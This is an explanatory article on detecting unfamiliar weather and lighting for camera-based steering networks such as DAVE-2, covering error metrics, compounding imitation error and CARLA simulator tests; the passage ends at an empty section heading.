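# Detecting unfamiliar weather and lighting in camera-based steering networks for autonomous vehicles

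## What does a steering network learn, and when is an image outside its training distribution?

A steering network is a neural network that maps camera images directly to a steering command. Engineers train it on recordings of people driving, and it tends to steer well in conditions that resemble those recordings. Rain heavier than any in the recordings, or much brighter light, can make it steer wrongly. The network returns a command for every image without a measure of confidence, so its output doesn't indicate when this happens. Researchers therefore run a separate program, called a detector, alongside the network. The detector compares incoming images with the training data and raises an alarm when they differ too much, so that another controller or a human driver can take over.

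The detector's task is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Most methods for it come from research on image classification, where a network sorts pictures into categories. Steering by neural network dates back to 1989, when Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small network that steered a vehicle from low-resolution images of the road.

### Learning from recorded driving

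The chip maker NVIDIA built the best-known modern example, DAVE-2. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) describe its training in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*. They mounted three cameras behind a car's windshield and recorded video together with the human driver's steering. They stored the steering as 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres, because r becomes infinite on a straight road. The value of 1/r is zero there, and it changes smoothly from negative for left turns to positive for right turns. A right-hand bend with a radius of 50 metres gives 0.02.

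Each training example pairs one image, x, with the recorded command, y. The network computes its own command, f(x), and the training software adjusts the network's roughly 250,000 weights to reduce the mean squared error over all n examples:

mean squared error = (1/n) × Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

If the network outputs 0.015 on the 50-metre bend, its error is 0.005 and that image adds 0.000025 to the sum. An error twice as large adds four times as much. This is the simplest form of imitation learning, in which the network's output is judged only against what the human driver did at that moment.

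With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimizing mean squared error would produce a network that outputs, for each image, the average of the commands people gave for that image. This average can be a bad command. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, that the same view can call for a left turn, a right turn or neither, depending on where the car is going. A network that averaged a left and a right turn would steer the car straight ahead. The DAVE-2 team avoided this problem by keeping only video in which the driver stayed in a lane.

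The network also learns this average only for images like those in the recordings. Training leaves its output unconstrained for an image unlike any of them. The NVIDIA engineers encountered this problem early, for reasons unrelated to weather. Human drivers rarely drift out of their lane, so the recordings hold few images of a car that needs to get back into it. The team added artificially shifted images, each with a steering command that would return the car to its proper position within two seconds. In the first field test, a small wheeled robot followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) explain why in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments*, a retrospective on the project under its later name. The training set had contained sideways shifts but no rotations, so the network could not recover when the robot pointed the wrong way, and the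 team fixed this by adding rotated images.

By March 2016 the team had collected about 72 hours of driving. On a typical drive in New Jersey the network steered about 98 per cent of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. Its early layers responded to the outline of an unpaved road, although no label had marked where the road was. That is encouraging, but the network can reduce its squared error by using any pattern that correlates with the right command, not only the road. For instance, the artificial shifts distort utility poles and other upright objects, and the 2020 retrospective warns that a network could learn the correction from this distortion and ignore the road.

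Current systems differ from camera-to-steering networks in both their inputs and their outputs. *FROST-Drive* (2026) takes images from several cameras, the car's past states and a driving intent. *S2Planner* (2026) takes images from three front cameras, along with speed, acceleration, recent motion and a driving command. Both output a planned trajectory. Guan and colleagues trace this move away from camera-to-steering regression across the whole field. NVIDIA's own network had made the change by 2020, because the path a given steering angle produces varies with the car and the road surface.

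### What "out of distribution" means

Whether an image is unfamiliar depends on the network's training set. For the 2017 Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, NVIDIA tuned a demonstration car with data collected on its closed course during an unusual rainy spell. Sunshine was therefore unfamiliar, and the car drove worse when the sun came out. Then the fencing and banners around the track changed, and the car failed to stay in its lane. Retraining on site with different lighting and trackside objects fixed both problems. Bojarski and colleagues report this as an anecdote, without measurements. DAVE-2's recordings, by contrast, already included rain, fog, snow, night driving and low-sun glare.

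*Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab et al., 2021) defines a scene as a short series of similar images that share conditions such as weather, brightness and road, and calls each of these conditions a feature. Features can be continuous, like the amount of rain, or discrete, like which stretch of road the car is on.

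Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call test data in-distribution when the joint probability P(X, Y) of the image X and the correct command Y is the same as in training, and OOD when it differs. Imitation training relies on the two being the same. If they are, the average error on the training images approaches the average error on the road, given enough recordings. If they differ, a low training error doesn't guarantee a low error on the road.

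Tamang and colleagues divide OOD data into two cases. In a covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(X), changes, but the relation between image and correct answer, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, heavier rain changes the appearance of a bend but leaves the correct steering roughly the same, though not exactly, since a wet road also offers less grip. In a semantic shift, the relation itself changes, typically because the images contain a new kind of object.

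The distinction comes from classification and fits steering loosely. Ramakrishna and colleagues include a test scene on a new road, with buildings and traffic lights absent from the training data, while rain and brightness stay within the training range. By the formula this may still be a covariate shift, because an unfamiliar building beside a bend does not alter how the car should take the bend, though most people would call it a change of content. For a steering network, it is more useful to ask whether the look of the scene changed or the things in it. In Las Vegas, the sun was a change of the first kind and the banners were a change of the second.

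### Cases that strain the definition

The formal definition compares whole collections of images, but a detector has to judge one image or a short run of them, so experimenters need a working rule. Ramakrishna and colleagues, who run a DAVE-2 network in the CARLA simulator, classify scenes by feature ranges. Their stated training range for both rain and brightness is 0 to 50 per cent, so a scene with 60 per cent rain counts as OOD. In an earlier demonstration with a smaller training set, rain at that level caused a steering error and the car hit a wall. The range rule is easy to apply but misclassifies some scenes.

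The clearest problem is that the rule checks each feature separately, while the definition concerns their joint distribution. In the eight training scenes, brightness never rose above 10 per cent when rain was heavy (40 or 50 per cent), and rain never rose above 5 per cent when brightness was high (25 or 40 per cent). Yet one test scene opens with rain at 50 and brightness at 40, and its first two seconds count as in-distribution because each value is within its own range. A detector that raises an alarm in those two seconds is arguably right, but the alarm would count as an error in the experiment. The rule also misses gaps within a range. Rain at 20 per cent passes as familiar, although the only rain values listed for the training scenes are 0, 5, 40 and 50.

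A network can also steer badly in conditions that its training data included, if those conditions were rare. Suppose that five minutes of DAVE-2's 72 hours showed fog at night. Those images would be in-distribution by definition, but they would make up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, so the network could steer badly through all of them with little effect on its average error. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a survey of such detectors across the life of a safety-critical system, give the example of a network that recognises traffic signs. If a rare sign appears in only a few training images, the network may never learn it, so they class the sign as OOD for that network even though it was in the training data.

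In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) apply the same view in a simple detector for aircraft landing images. They measure four properties of every training image, including brightness, fit a probability curve to each property, and flag any new image that falls in the extreme tail, such as the outermost 1 per cent. The detector will also flag some of its own training images, which they accept because they think nobody should trust a model where it has had so little data.

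Rain at 51 per cent is OOD because the training range ends at 50, but the car quite possibly steers exactly as it did at 50. The limit is where the designers stopped sampling, and nothing about the road changes there. Dario and colleagues allow for OOD inputs that a model handles correctly and in-distribution inputs on which it fails. Calling an image OOD describes its relation to the training data and doesn't establish whether the car will steer unsafely.

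Whether an image is outside the training distribution is a matter of degree. It depends on how probable the image, with its particular combination of features, is given the training data. To label images simply as inside or outside the distribution, someone has to choose a probability cut-off.

### Unfamiliar images, degraded images and the design domain

An unfamiliar image may still contain everything needed to steer, whereas sensor degradation removes information from the image itself. When glare pushes a patch of pixels to their maximum reading, a lane marking and the asphalt next to it produce the same value, and no later processing can tell them apart. Training on more glare does not help much, because if a left-hand and a right-hand bend both appear as the same white patch, a network trained to minimize squared error can do no better than return the average of the two steering commands.

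The two faults can occur separately or together. The Las Vegas course in sunshine was unfamiliar, though the camera presumably recorded it well enough. Low-sun glare was familiar to DAVE-2 because the recordings included it, but it could still wipe out part of an image. Heavy rain can cause both faults. It darkens the scene and covers the road in reflections, which is unfamiliar to a network trained on drizzle, while drops on the glass and spray from other cars hide the lane markings. Strong glare can also cause both, by giving an image a brightness absent from the training set and saturating the part that shows the road. The first DAVE, a 50-centimetre robot car that preceded NVIDIA's DAVE-2, drove towards the sun whenever it was low in the camera's view. Either fault, or both together, would explain this behaviour.

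Detectors that use only images have trouble distinguishing unfamiliar conditions from lost information. Hodge and colleagues list both blurred camera images and rain beyond the design maximum as causes of covariate shift. Dario and colleagues test their detectors on artificially brightened, blurred, fogged and noisy images, which they use to represent both weather and faulty hardware. The difference matters to whoever has to fix the car, because more recordings may solve the problem of unfamiliar conditions, but lost information calls for a clean windshield or another sensor.

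The edge of the training data is easy to confuse with the boundary of the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and levels of rain. The ODD is a written specification, while the training distribution depends on the data that engineers managed to collect. Hodge and colleagues stress that nobody can assume the system's safety guarantees hold outside the ODD. Ideally the training data cover the whole ODD, and Hodge and colleagues want developers to argue explicitly that they do.

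An ODD may permit heavy rain while the training recordings contain only drizzle, in which case a downpour is OOD but still within the conditions the car is supposed to handle. Training data can also include images from outside the ODD. Dario and colleagues wrote an ODD for a system that finds runways in images taken during landing, then checked a published training set of 12,212 synthetic images against it. Only 7,868 of them, about 64 per cent, came from aircraft positions and attitudes that the ODD allowed. The ODD also required clear daylight, but they could not check this because the records attached to the images did not include the weather.

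A car can compare its position, speed or rain-sensor reading with written ODD limits, but it can only estimate statistically whether an image resembles the training data, and that estimate can be wrong.

### How to count a detector's errors

Hodge and colleagues ask developers to state what they need from a detector in numbers that someone can test, since a demand for a "robust" detector gives them nothing to aim at. The basic numbers come from a table of outcomes. Imagine a drive of 1,000 images, 100 of which are OOD:

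| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD image | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| In-distribution image | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The 20 OOD images without an alarm are misses. The 45 alarms on in-distribution images are false alarms, and as a share of the 900 they give a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of OOD images that the detector catches: 80 out of 100, or 0.80. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: 80 out of 125, or 0.64. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.71. (Readers of Ramakrishna and colleagues should know that their printed formulas for precision and recall are swapped relative to their own verbal definitions. F1 comes out the same either way.)

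Precision depends heavily on how common unfamiliar images are. On a drive of 10,000 images, again with 100 that are OOD, the same detector still catches 80, but 5 per cent of the 9,900 familiar images is 495 false alarms, and precision falls to 0.14. Most driving takes place in ordinary conditions, so a test set full of rainstorms will overstate the detector's precision on the road. The number of false alarms also depends on the image rate. Ramakrishna and colleagues process 13 images a second, so a false-positive rate of 5 per cent on single images means about 39 false alarms a minute.

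All these figures assume a fixed alarm threshold. A detector normally computes a score for each image and raises an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more OOD images but also raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, with ties counted as half. If two OOD images score 3 and 5 and three in-distribution images score 1, 2 and 4, the OOD image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. An uninformative score gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one gives 1.

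AUROC is useful for comparing methods, but it summarizes performance across all detection thresholds, and a car uses only one at a time. Hodge and colleagues suggest a more practical requirement, which sets a maximum false-positive rate at a stated true-positive rate.

None of these measures includes detection delay, the number of images or seconds between the start of a shift and the alarm. It has to be reported separately, because a detector can have high recall and still raise the alarm late. The OOD test scenes of Ramakrishna and colleagues last 20 seconds, or 260 images, and the shift comes after two seconds, which leaves 234 OOD images. A detector that missed the first 20 of these and caught all the rest would have a recall of 0.91, but it would raise no alarm for the first second and a half of the shift. In that time their simulated car, which moves at half a metre per second, would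 travel less than a metre, while a car at a motorway speed of 30 metres per second would travel about 46 metres.

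## How do rain and brightness cause steering errors, and how do the errors lead to a collision?

The distance a car covers before an alarm matters because the steering may already be wrong. Rain and changing light cause steering errors mainly by altering the edges and contrasts in the image. The first layers of a network like DAVE-2 slide small grids of weights across the image, multiplying the pixel values under each grid by its weights and adding up the results. In a trained network, many grids produce large sums where bright pixels border dark ones. Later layers combine these sums, and the last layer turns them into a steering command.

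Rain weakens the useful edges and adds misleading ones. Drops on the windshield blur what is behind them, and falling rain lowers the contrast of the whole view. Wet asphalt reflects headlights and bright sky as pale streaks that run towards the camera, much as lane markings do. Light from a low sun scatters inside the lens and spreads a haze over the image, which reduces the contrast between lane markings and asphalt. A low sun also casts long, sharp shadows across the lane. In darkness the camera collects little light, and amplifying the signal also amplifies random noise. The edge of the road may disappear beyond the reach of the headlights.

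The network returns a steering angle for any image, even television static, because its last layer computes a weighted sum. A wrong angle also usually looks plausible. For example, a mistaken command of 2 degrees on a straight road would be correct on a gentle bend.

### Two failures in simulation

In their earlier demonstration, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained the DAVE-2 network on images from only two scenes and then ran three tests on a straight road in CARLA. The network steered accurately when rain and brightness were within the training range. When precipitation was 60 per cent, outside that range, the steering commands deviated from their normal values and the car crashed into a side wall. In the last test, brightness stayed at a familiar 20 per cent for ten seconds and then jumped to 50 per cent. The commands were accurate until the jump and wrong for the ten seconds after it,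 though the paper does not mention a collision. The tests show that such failures can happen, but one example of each condition is too few to estimate how often.

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, report a collision involving a braking system rather than a steering network. A network estimates the distance to a stopped car ahead from camera images, and a separate controller uses this estimate and the car's speed to set the brakes. They trained the network on 8,160 images with CARLA's precipitation setting between 0 and 20 out of 100. On test images from the same range, its average error was 0.56 metres. The car started about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 km/h, and the controller was meant to stop it 1 to 3 metres short of the other car. In one example with rain in the training range, it stopped after seven seconds,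 1.98 metres away.

In the example with heavier rain, the precipitation setting rose gradually and passed 20 after two seconds. The error in the distance estimate then grew to almost 11 metres, several times the gap the controller was aiming for, and the car was still moving when it reached the one in front. If the network placed the other car 11 metres too far away, even a controller that responded perfectly to the estimate would hit it.

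The rain in this simulation changed only the images, not the tyres' grip, so the collision was caused entirely by the error in the distance estimate. A real wet road would also lengthen the braking distance. Cai and Koutsoukos ran 92 episodes with rain heavier than any in the training data, but they stopped each one at the first alarm, so the experiment doesn't provide a collision rate.

### How long a steering error takes to move the car out of its lane

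A wrong braking estimate matters when the car runs out of road. A wrong steering angle moves the car sideways from the start, slowly at first and then faster. The usual approximation treats the car as a bicycle with wheelbase L, the distance between the axles. If the front wheels are off by a small constant angle δ, in radians, the heading changes at a rate of v × δ / L, where v is the speed. After t seconds the heading is wrong by v × δ × t / L. The car moves sideways at v times this angle, and adding up the sideways movement gives:

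lateral offset = v² × δ × t² / (2 × L)

With a steering error of 1 degree (0.01745 radians) and a wheelbase of 2.7 metres, a car travelling at speed v drifts sideways by v² × 0.01745 × t² / (2 × 2.7) metres in t seconds. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), it starts to leave the lane after about 1.1 seconds. At 0.5 metres per second, the speed of Ramakrishna and colleagues' simulated car, it takes about 32 seconds.

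In both cases the car travels about 16 metres before it crosses the line, because speed and time enter the formula only as the product v × t. In a 20-second simulated test at half a metre per second, the car covers only 10 metres, and a steady 1-degree error moves it 0.32 metres sideways. The error would have to be about 2.6 degrees for the car to cross the line within that distance. A network that keeps the car in its lane throughout such a slow test could still steer it out of the lane within a couple of seconds at road speed.

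The figure of 1.1 seconds applies when nothing corrects the error. Normally, when the car drifts to the right, the lane moves to the left in the image and the network steers left. Suppose it steers back by 2 degrees for every metre of offset. A constant error of 1 degree then pushes the car half a metre to the side, where the correction cancels the error, and the car stays in its lane. (This ignores any weaving around the balance point.) If rain blurs the lane edges so that the network steers back by only 1 degree per metre, the same error pushes the car a full metre to the side and over the line. Bad weather can therefore cause a lane departure by adding an error or by weakening the correction.

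A car leaves its lane sooner after a sudden change than after a gradual one because the whole error acts from the first image. If the 1-degree error instead builds up evenly over five seconds, the offset is v² × r × t³ / (6 × L), where r is the increase in the error per second. At 15 metres per second, the car then leaves the lane after about 2.6 seconds. A gradual change also starts in conditions close to the training data, where the network may still steer well. In the episodes of Cai and Koutsoukos, precipitation rose by 2 to 10 points a second, so it took at least two seconds to climb from 20 to 40. When a car comes out of a tunnel into low sun, the light changes suddenly, and the camera's automatic exposure may need several images to adjust. The detector and the car's speed determine whether an alarm can sound before the car leaves its lane.

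Ramakrishna and colleagues treat sudden changes, which they call change points, as a risk in their own right. Their brightness test can't separate this risk from the effect of the new brightness level, because 50 per cent brightness was outside what the network had been trained on. The network might have steered just as badly if the brightness had risen slowly to that level.

### Compounding error

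A steering error also changes the next image. If the error leaves the car half a metre to the right of its usual path and turned by a few degrees, the camera records a view that is rare in careful driving. The network is more likely to make another error on this view, which moves the car farther off its path and makes the next view even less familiar. Researchers call this compounding error, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces the observation back to Pomerleau's early work.

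NVIDIA used shifted and rotated images to teach its network to correct the car's drift. The engineers made these images from ordinary recordings, so they show an off-centre car only in the recorded weather. If the car drifts off-centre in much heavier rain, the camera image differs from those recordings in both viewpoint and weather, and the network may not have learned how to correct the steering.

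Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on how costly compounding can be. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as:

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T² × ε

Here π is the trained network, π* is the expert it imitates, and J is the expected total cost over T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the network chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the situations the expert encounters.

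Until its first mistake, the network does what the expert would do. Over T decisions on the expert's path, the chance of a mistake is at most T × ε. After a mistake, the network may be in situations it never trained on, and in the worst case every remaining decision has the maximum cost of 1, for a total of up to T. Multiplying this total by the chance of a mistake gives T² × ε.

A 20-second drive at 13 images a second involves 260 decisions. With an error rate of 0.001, mistakes that each added 1 to the cost and had no further consequences would raise the expected cost by 0.26. The bound allows an increase of up to 67.6. Ross and colleagues note that the bound is tight, so in some problems the cost does grow with the square of T, the number of decisions.

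The outcome is much better if the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps. Let u be the most that one mistake can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If ε is now the error rate in the situations the network itself brings about, the extra cost is at most u × T × ε. With u = 5, this limit is 1.3 in the example. Ross and colleagues train such a network with a method they call DAgger, for dataset aggregation. They let the network drive, ask the expert for the right action in every situation it reaches, and retrain it on all the data collected so far. On a road, u depends on speed and surroundings. At 15 metres per second beside a wall, a few wrong commands may leave even a perfect driver no room to recover.

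The bound suits steering badly because it counts any action that differs from the expert's as wrong. Steering angles are continuous, and a network almost never reproduces a driver's angle exactly, so ε would be close to 1 and the bound would be useless. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove a more pessimistic result for the continuous case. In some control problems, a network's error while in control exceeds its error on the expert's recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even in a stable system, where disturbances would die out by themselves.

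Their proof uses pairs of systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the recordings, although each needs a correction that destabilizes the other. A network that imitates the expert closely will therefore destabilize one of them. The result holds for any training method that learns only from recordings, provided the network always gives the same output for the same input and changes it smoothly as the input changes, which is at least roughly true of DAVE-2. However, the theorem only establishes that such systems exist, and Simchowitz and colleagues constructed theirs for the proof. Errors may compound far less for a car in a lane. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that compounding stays limited if the recordings are spread widely enough around the expert's path, which supports NVIDIA's decision to add images of a displaced car.

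None of these results covers a change in the weather, because they start from the error on situations like those in the recordings. Unfamiliar rain changes the images even when the car is exactly where a human driver would have it, so the error is larger at the first step and compounds from there.

### Why error on recorded images is a poor guide

The easiest way to test a steering network is in open loop, where engineers run it on recorded images and compare its commands with the driver's. The commands don't affect the next image, so errors can't compound. In a closed-loop test, the network steers the car, so an error changes what the camera records next and can lead to further errors.

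In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured the mean squared steering error of 45 networks on recorded images and the share of trips each network completed when it drove in CARLA. Among the half of the networks with the lowest recorded error, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.39 in absolute value, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. The correlation across all the networks may be stronger, because narrowing the range of errors tends to lower a correlation. But the low figure is the relevant one for developers, who mostly have to choose between networks that all do well on recordings.

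Two of the networks had similar average errors on recordings, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A brief mistake at a bend hardly changes an average over thousands of images.

The direction of the errors matters too. Codevilla and colleagues point out that errors unrelated from one image to the next may only make the car weave slightly, while a steady bias to one side leads to a crash. By the drift formula, a constant 1-degree error at 15 metres per second moves the car 0.85 metres sideways in 1.1 seconds. If the direction of the 1-degree error is random for each image, at 13 images a second, the typical offset after the same time is about 0.26 metres. The mean squared error is the same in both cases. But bias can't be the whole explanation, because when Codevilla and colleagues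 tried a measure that adds up errors over successive images, which gives a steady bias more weight, it predicted driving no better.

Adding images from two side-facing cameras to the recordings raised the correlation to 0.77. These images resemble what a car's front camera records when the car has turned away from its path, so they test whether the network can recover. This result fits the account of compounding error well.

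The gap persists in newer systems. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a closed-loop benchmark with 28 kinds of safety-critical traffic events. The best of 20 learned driving policies succeeded in 62 per cent of cases, while a planner with hand-written rules succeeded in 81 per cent. Better open-loop scores did not reliably lead to better driving.

### How much change a driving model tolerates

Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, measured how much change in brightness a steering network tolerates. They trained networks based on NVIDIA's design on images from a driving game. They then added the same amount to every pixel value in recorded frames, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (full brightness). With 40 added, the network steered much like the reference controller. With 80 added, it could barely follow the reference, and with 120 it no longer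 steered. They put the limit of safe operation between 40 and 80, and reported roughly the same tolerance for darkening.

Saturation probably explains much of this. Suppose a lane marking has a pixel value of 200 and the asphalt next to it 110, a difference of 90. Adding 40 to both gives 240 and 150, still a difference of 90. Adding 80 would take the marking to 280, but the scale ends at 255, so the difference shrinks to 65. Adding 120 shrinks it to 25. The edge stays intact until the marking reaches 255 and then fades quickly.

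The limits are rough. Sikar and Garcez judged them by comparing steering curves on recorded frames, so a small steady bias that would carry a car out of its lane could pass as safe. Real changes in light also don't add a fixed amount to each pixel, and a camera adjusts its exposure to compensate. Sikar and Garcez's pixel values can't be converted into CARLA's brightness percentages.

Bad weather also affects planners that output a trajectory. *GraphWorld* (2026) reports tests on recorded street scenes with artificial snow, rain and fog. In each kind of weather, its planner's collision rate was about twice as high as on clean images. An older planner, SparseDrive, had about twice GraphWorld's collision rate in the same weather. The tests were open-loop, so a collision means that the planned path would have hit something in the recording.

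Closed-loop results are harder to interpret when more than the weather changes. One of the networks tested by Codevilla and colleagues completed 96 per cent of its trips in a familiar town in clear weather and 52 per cent in a new town in light rain at sunset. Some of the drop must be due to the new streets. *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the images. It tests a camera-based driving policy in CARLA in heavy fog and night-time glare, with and without a module that adds thermal information to the images. With the module, the same policy completed more routes and had fewer collisions and lane infractions without retraining, so at least some of its problems came from the images it received.

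The most direct measurements come from *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026), in which a DAVE-2-type network controlled a Volkswagen Passat at 20 km/h on a public street with parked cars and no lane markings. While the car drove, software altered the live camera images before they reached the network. The team started at the highest of five severity levels and moved down a level after each failure. They had also applied the same alterations to a recorded drive and measured how far the steering commands moved from those for the unaltered images. For some of the alterations, the table compares the results on the road with the steering error on the recorded drive, averaged over all five levels.

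| Alteration | Mean squared change in steering on recorded images (radians² at the steering wheel) | Result on the road, Lambertenghi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sun glare | 1.27 | Turned too little in bends at levels 3 to 5; completed the route at level 2 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed the route at level 5 |
| Darkening | 0.56 | Turned too little at level 5; completed the route at level 4 |
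| JPEG compression | 0.35 | Turned too much at levels 3 to 5; completed the route at level 2 |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | Collided at level 5; completed the route at level 4 |
| Brightening | 0.07 | Completed the route at level 5 |

In both tests, glare was harmful and brightening was harmless. For conditions between these extremes, the recorded error was a poor predictor of collisions. Raindrops changed the steering eight times as much as the high-pass filter did, but the car completed the route with raindrops and hit an obstacle 96 per cent of the way along with the filter. A mean squared change of 0.10 corresponds to about 18 degrees at the steering wheel, which in a typical car is a little over 1 degree at the front wheels. This is the size of error used in the drift calculation, and if it were constant, it would take a car out of its lane in about three seconds at 20 km/h.

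The high-pass filter keeps fine edges and removes gradual changes in brightness, so it should have done little harm if the network relied on edges alone. It may have done more because the network also used the broad shading of the road surface, or because the filtered images were too unlike its training data.

Lambertenghi and colleagues appear to have done one drive per setting, so single results may be partly due to chance. Their artificial rain and fog took too long to compute for live driving, and neither was tested on the road. They did compare the original network with one retrained on a mixture of clean and altered images in real conditions, including raindrops, glare and wet roads, with three runs in each condition. They report that retraining made the steering more robust in these conditions without worsening its performance in normal ones. Three runs per condition are enough to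 show a large improvement but too few to establish how often the retrained network would still fail.

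## How are weather and lighting shifts tested in a simulator?

In a driving simulator, researchers can start a downpour at a chosen second or repeat a drive with only the rain changed, which they can't do on a real street. Crashes in a simulator also injure nobody. Ramakrishna and colleagues, as well as Cai and Koutsoukos, test their detectors in CARLA, an open-source simulator that generates the car's camera images and moves the car according to the commands it receives.

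Experimenters set the weather in the CARLA simulator with numbers. Precipitation and cloudiness each range from 0 to 100, and the sun's height is an angle, with 90 degrees directly overhead. Fog and puddles have their own settings, so a road can have puddles without rain. The precipitation scale has no physical unit, so a value of 60 doesn't correspond to a known number of millimetres an hour.

In a simulator, experimenters can change the weather or lighting alone. For *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025), researchers logged the position of every vehicle and pedestrian during simulated drives in clear weather, then replayed the same drives in fog, rain and at night. They consider such matched images practically impossible to obtain with real sensors. If a steering network gives different commands for two matched images, the weather or lighting must be the reason, because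 nothing else in the view has changed.

The experimenter also knows exactly when a shift begins. In the braking example from Cai and Koutsoukos, precipitation passed the training limit of 20 at the 40th image, so the detection delay can be measured by counting the images from there to the alarm. With a video of real rain, someone would have to judge by eye when drizzle turned into a heavy shower. The detectors in that study responded within about a second on average, so misjudging the start by one second would create an error as large as the delay.

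### Sudden and gradual changes

Ramakrishna and colleagues recorded eight training scenes of 750 images each while CARLA's autopilot drove. At 13 images a second and half a metre a second, each scene covers about 29 metres of road. They trained on 4,000 of the 6,000 images and kept the other 2,000 as a calibration set, a sample of familiar images against which the detector later judges whether a new image is unusual. They then made five test scenes, each 20 seconds and 260 images long:

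| Test scene | Precipitation | Brightness | Cloudiness | Road segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0 | 0 | 25 | 3 |
| High precipitation | 40, then 60 | 0 | 50 | 2 |
| High brightness | 0 | 25, then 60 | 50 | 2 |
| High precipitation and brightness | 50, then 75 | 40, then 60 | 25 | 2 |
| New road | 0 | 0 | 50 | 7 |

Each weather scene starts inside the training range of 0 to 50 and jumps outside it after two seconds. (The caption of the paper's table of scenes puts the jump at 20 seconds, but the scene would be over by then.)

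The sun stays directly overhead in all five scenes, and the scene descriptions list brightness separately from the weather settings. The high-brightness scene therefore tests the effect of a brighter image, without the long shadows and glare of a low sun.

Some test scenes also differ from the training data in ways their names don't suggest. The stated training range for cloudiness is 0 to 50, but all the training scenes the paper describes have a value of 25. Three test scenes have a value of 50, so their skies are unfamiliar from the first image. The detector raised no alarm on the nominal scene, which should be familiar throughout, even though it takes place on road segment 3 and the training scenes described use only segments 1 and 2.

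Each kind of shift has in effect been tried only once, because consecutive images are about 4 centimetres apart on the road and the 260 images in a scene are nearly copies of one another. A detector that misses half of all such shifts would pass a single trial half the time. The nominal scene is similarly weak evidence about false alarms. A detector that raises one false alarm a minute on average, at random moments, has about a 72 per cent chance of raising none in the scene's 20 seconds.

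Cai and Koutsoukos ran many more trials of a single kind of shift, for their braking system. In each of 200 test episodes, precipitation began at a random value r₀ between 0 and 10 and then rose steadily:

r(t) = r₀ + β × (t − t₀)

The index t is the image number, at 20 images per second. Precipitation starts rising at a random image t₀ between the 10th and the 30th and stops rising between the 90th and the 110th. The slope β is between 0.1 and 0.5 per image. With r₀ = 5, β = 0.3 and t₀ = 20, precipitation reaches 20 at image 70, 3.5 seconds into the episode. The final value can range from 6 to 60.

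Precipitation stayed within the training range in 108 episodes and left it in 92. If Cai and Koutsoukos had drawn every value uniformly, about 156 episodes would have left the range, so they probably drew the slopes differently or selected episodes to get a more even split. An even split provides enough episodes of each kind to measure both misses and false alarms, but the precision measured on it isn't realistic.

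Detection delay is easier to interpret after a jump than on a ramp. When precipitation on a ramp has just passed 20, the images look almost exactly like training images, and it is reasonable for a detector not to raise an alarm. An alarm 20 images later comes at a precipitation level of 22 on the gentlest slope and 30 on the steepest, so the same delay can reflect quite different sensitivity. A jump from 40 to 60 avoids this ambiguity, but it skips everything between 50 and 60 and therefore can't show how far conditions have to go beyond the training range before the detector responds. Running the same scene twice, once with a jump and once with a slow rise to the same level, would separate the effect of a sudden change from the effect of heavy rain.

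Both designs count an alarm as correct when a feature has left its training range, regardless of how the network steers. Another option is to set the limit where steering fails. Sikar and Garcez did this for brightness, testing every whole-number shift in pixel values from −120 to +120 and finding a limit between 40 and 80. A limit based on steering is more relevant to safety, but it applies to only one network and can change with retraining. A range limit holds for every network trained on the same images.

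A car also cannot directly measure how far its current image has shifted. Sikar and Garcez therefore suggest counting how many pixels have each brightness level and comparing the counts with those of a training image. They propose rejecting images whose counts overlap with the training image's by less than 40 per cent. In the 20 pairs of images they list, this threshold rejects every shift of 80 in either direction. It also rejects 14 of the 40 cases with a shift of 40, an amount they had judged safe.

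### Adding weather to existing images

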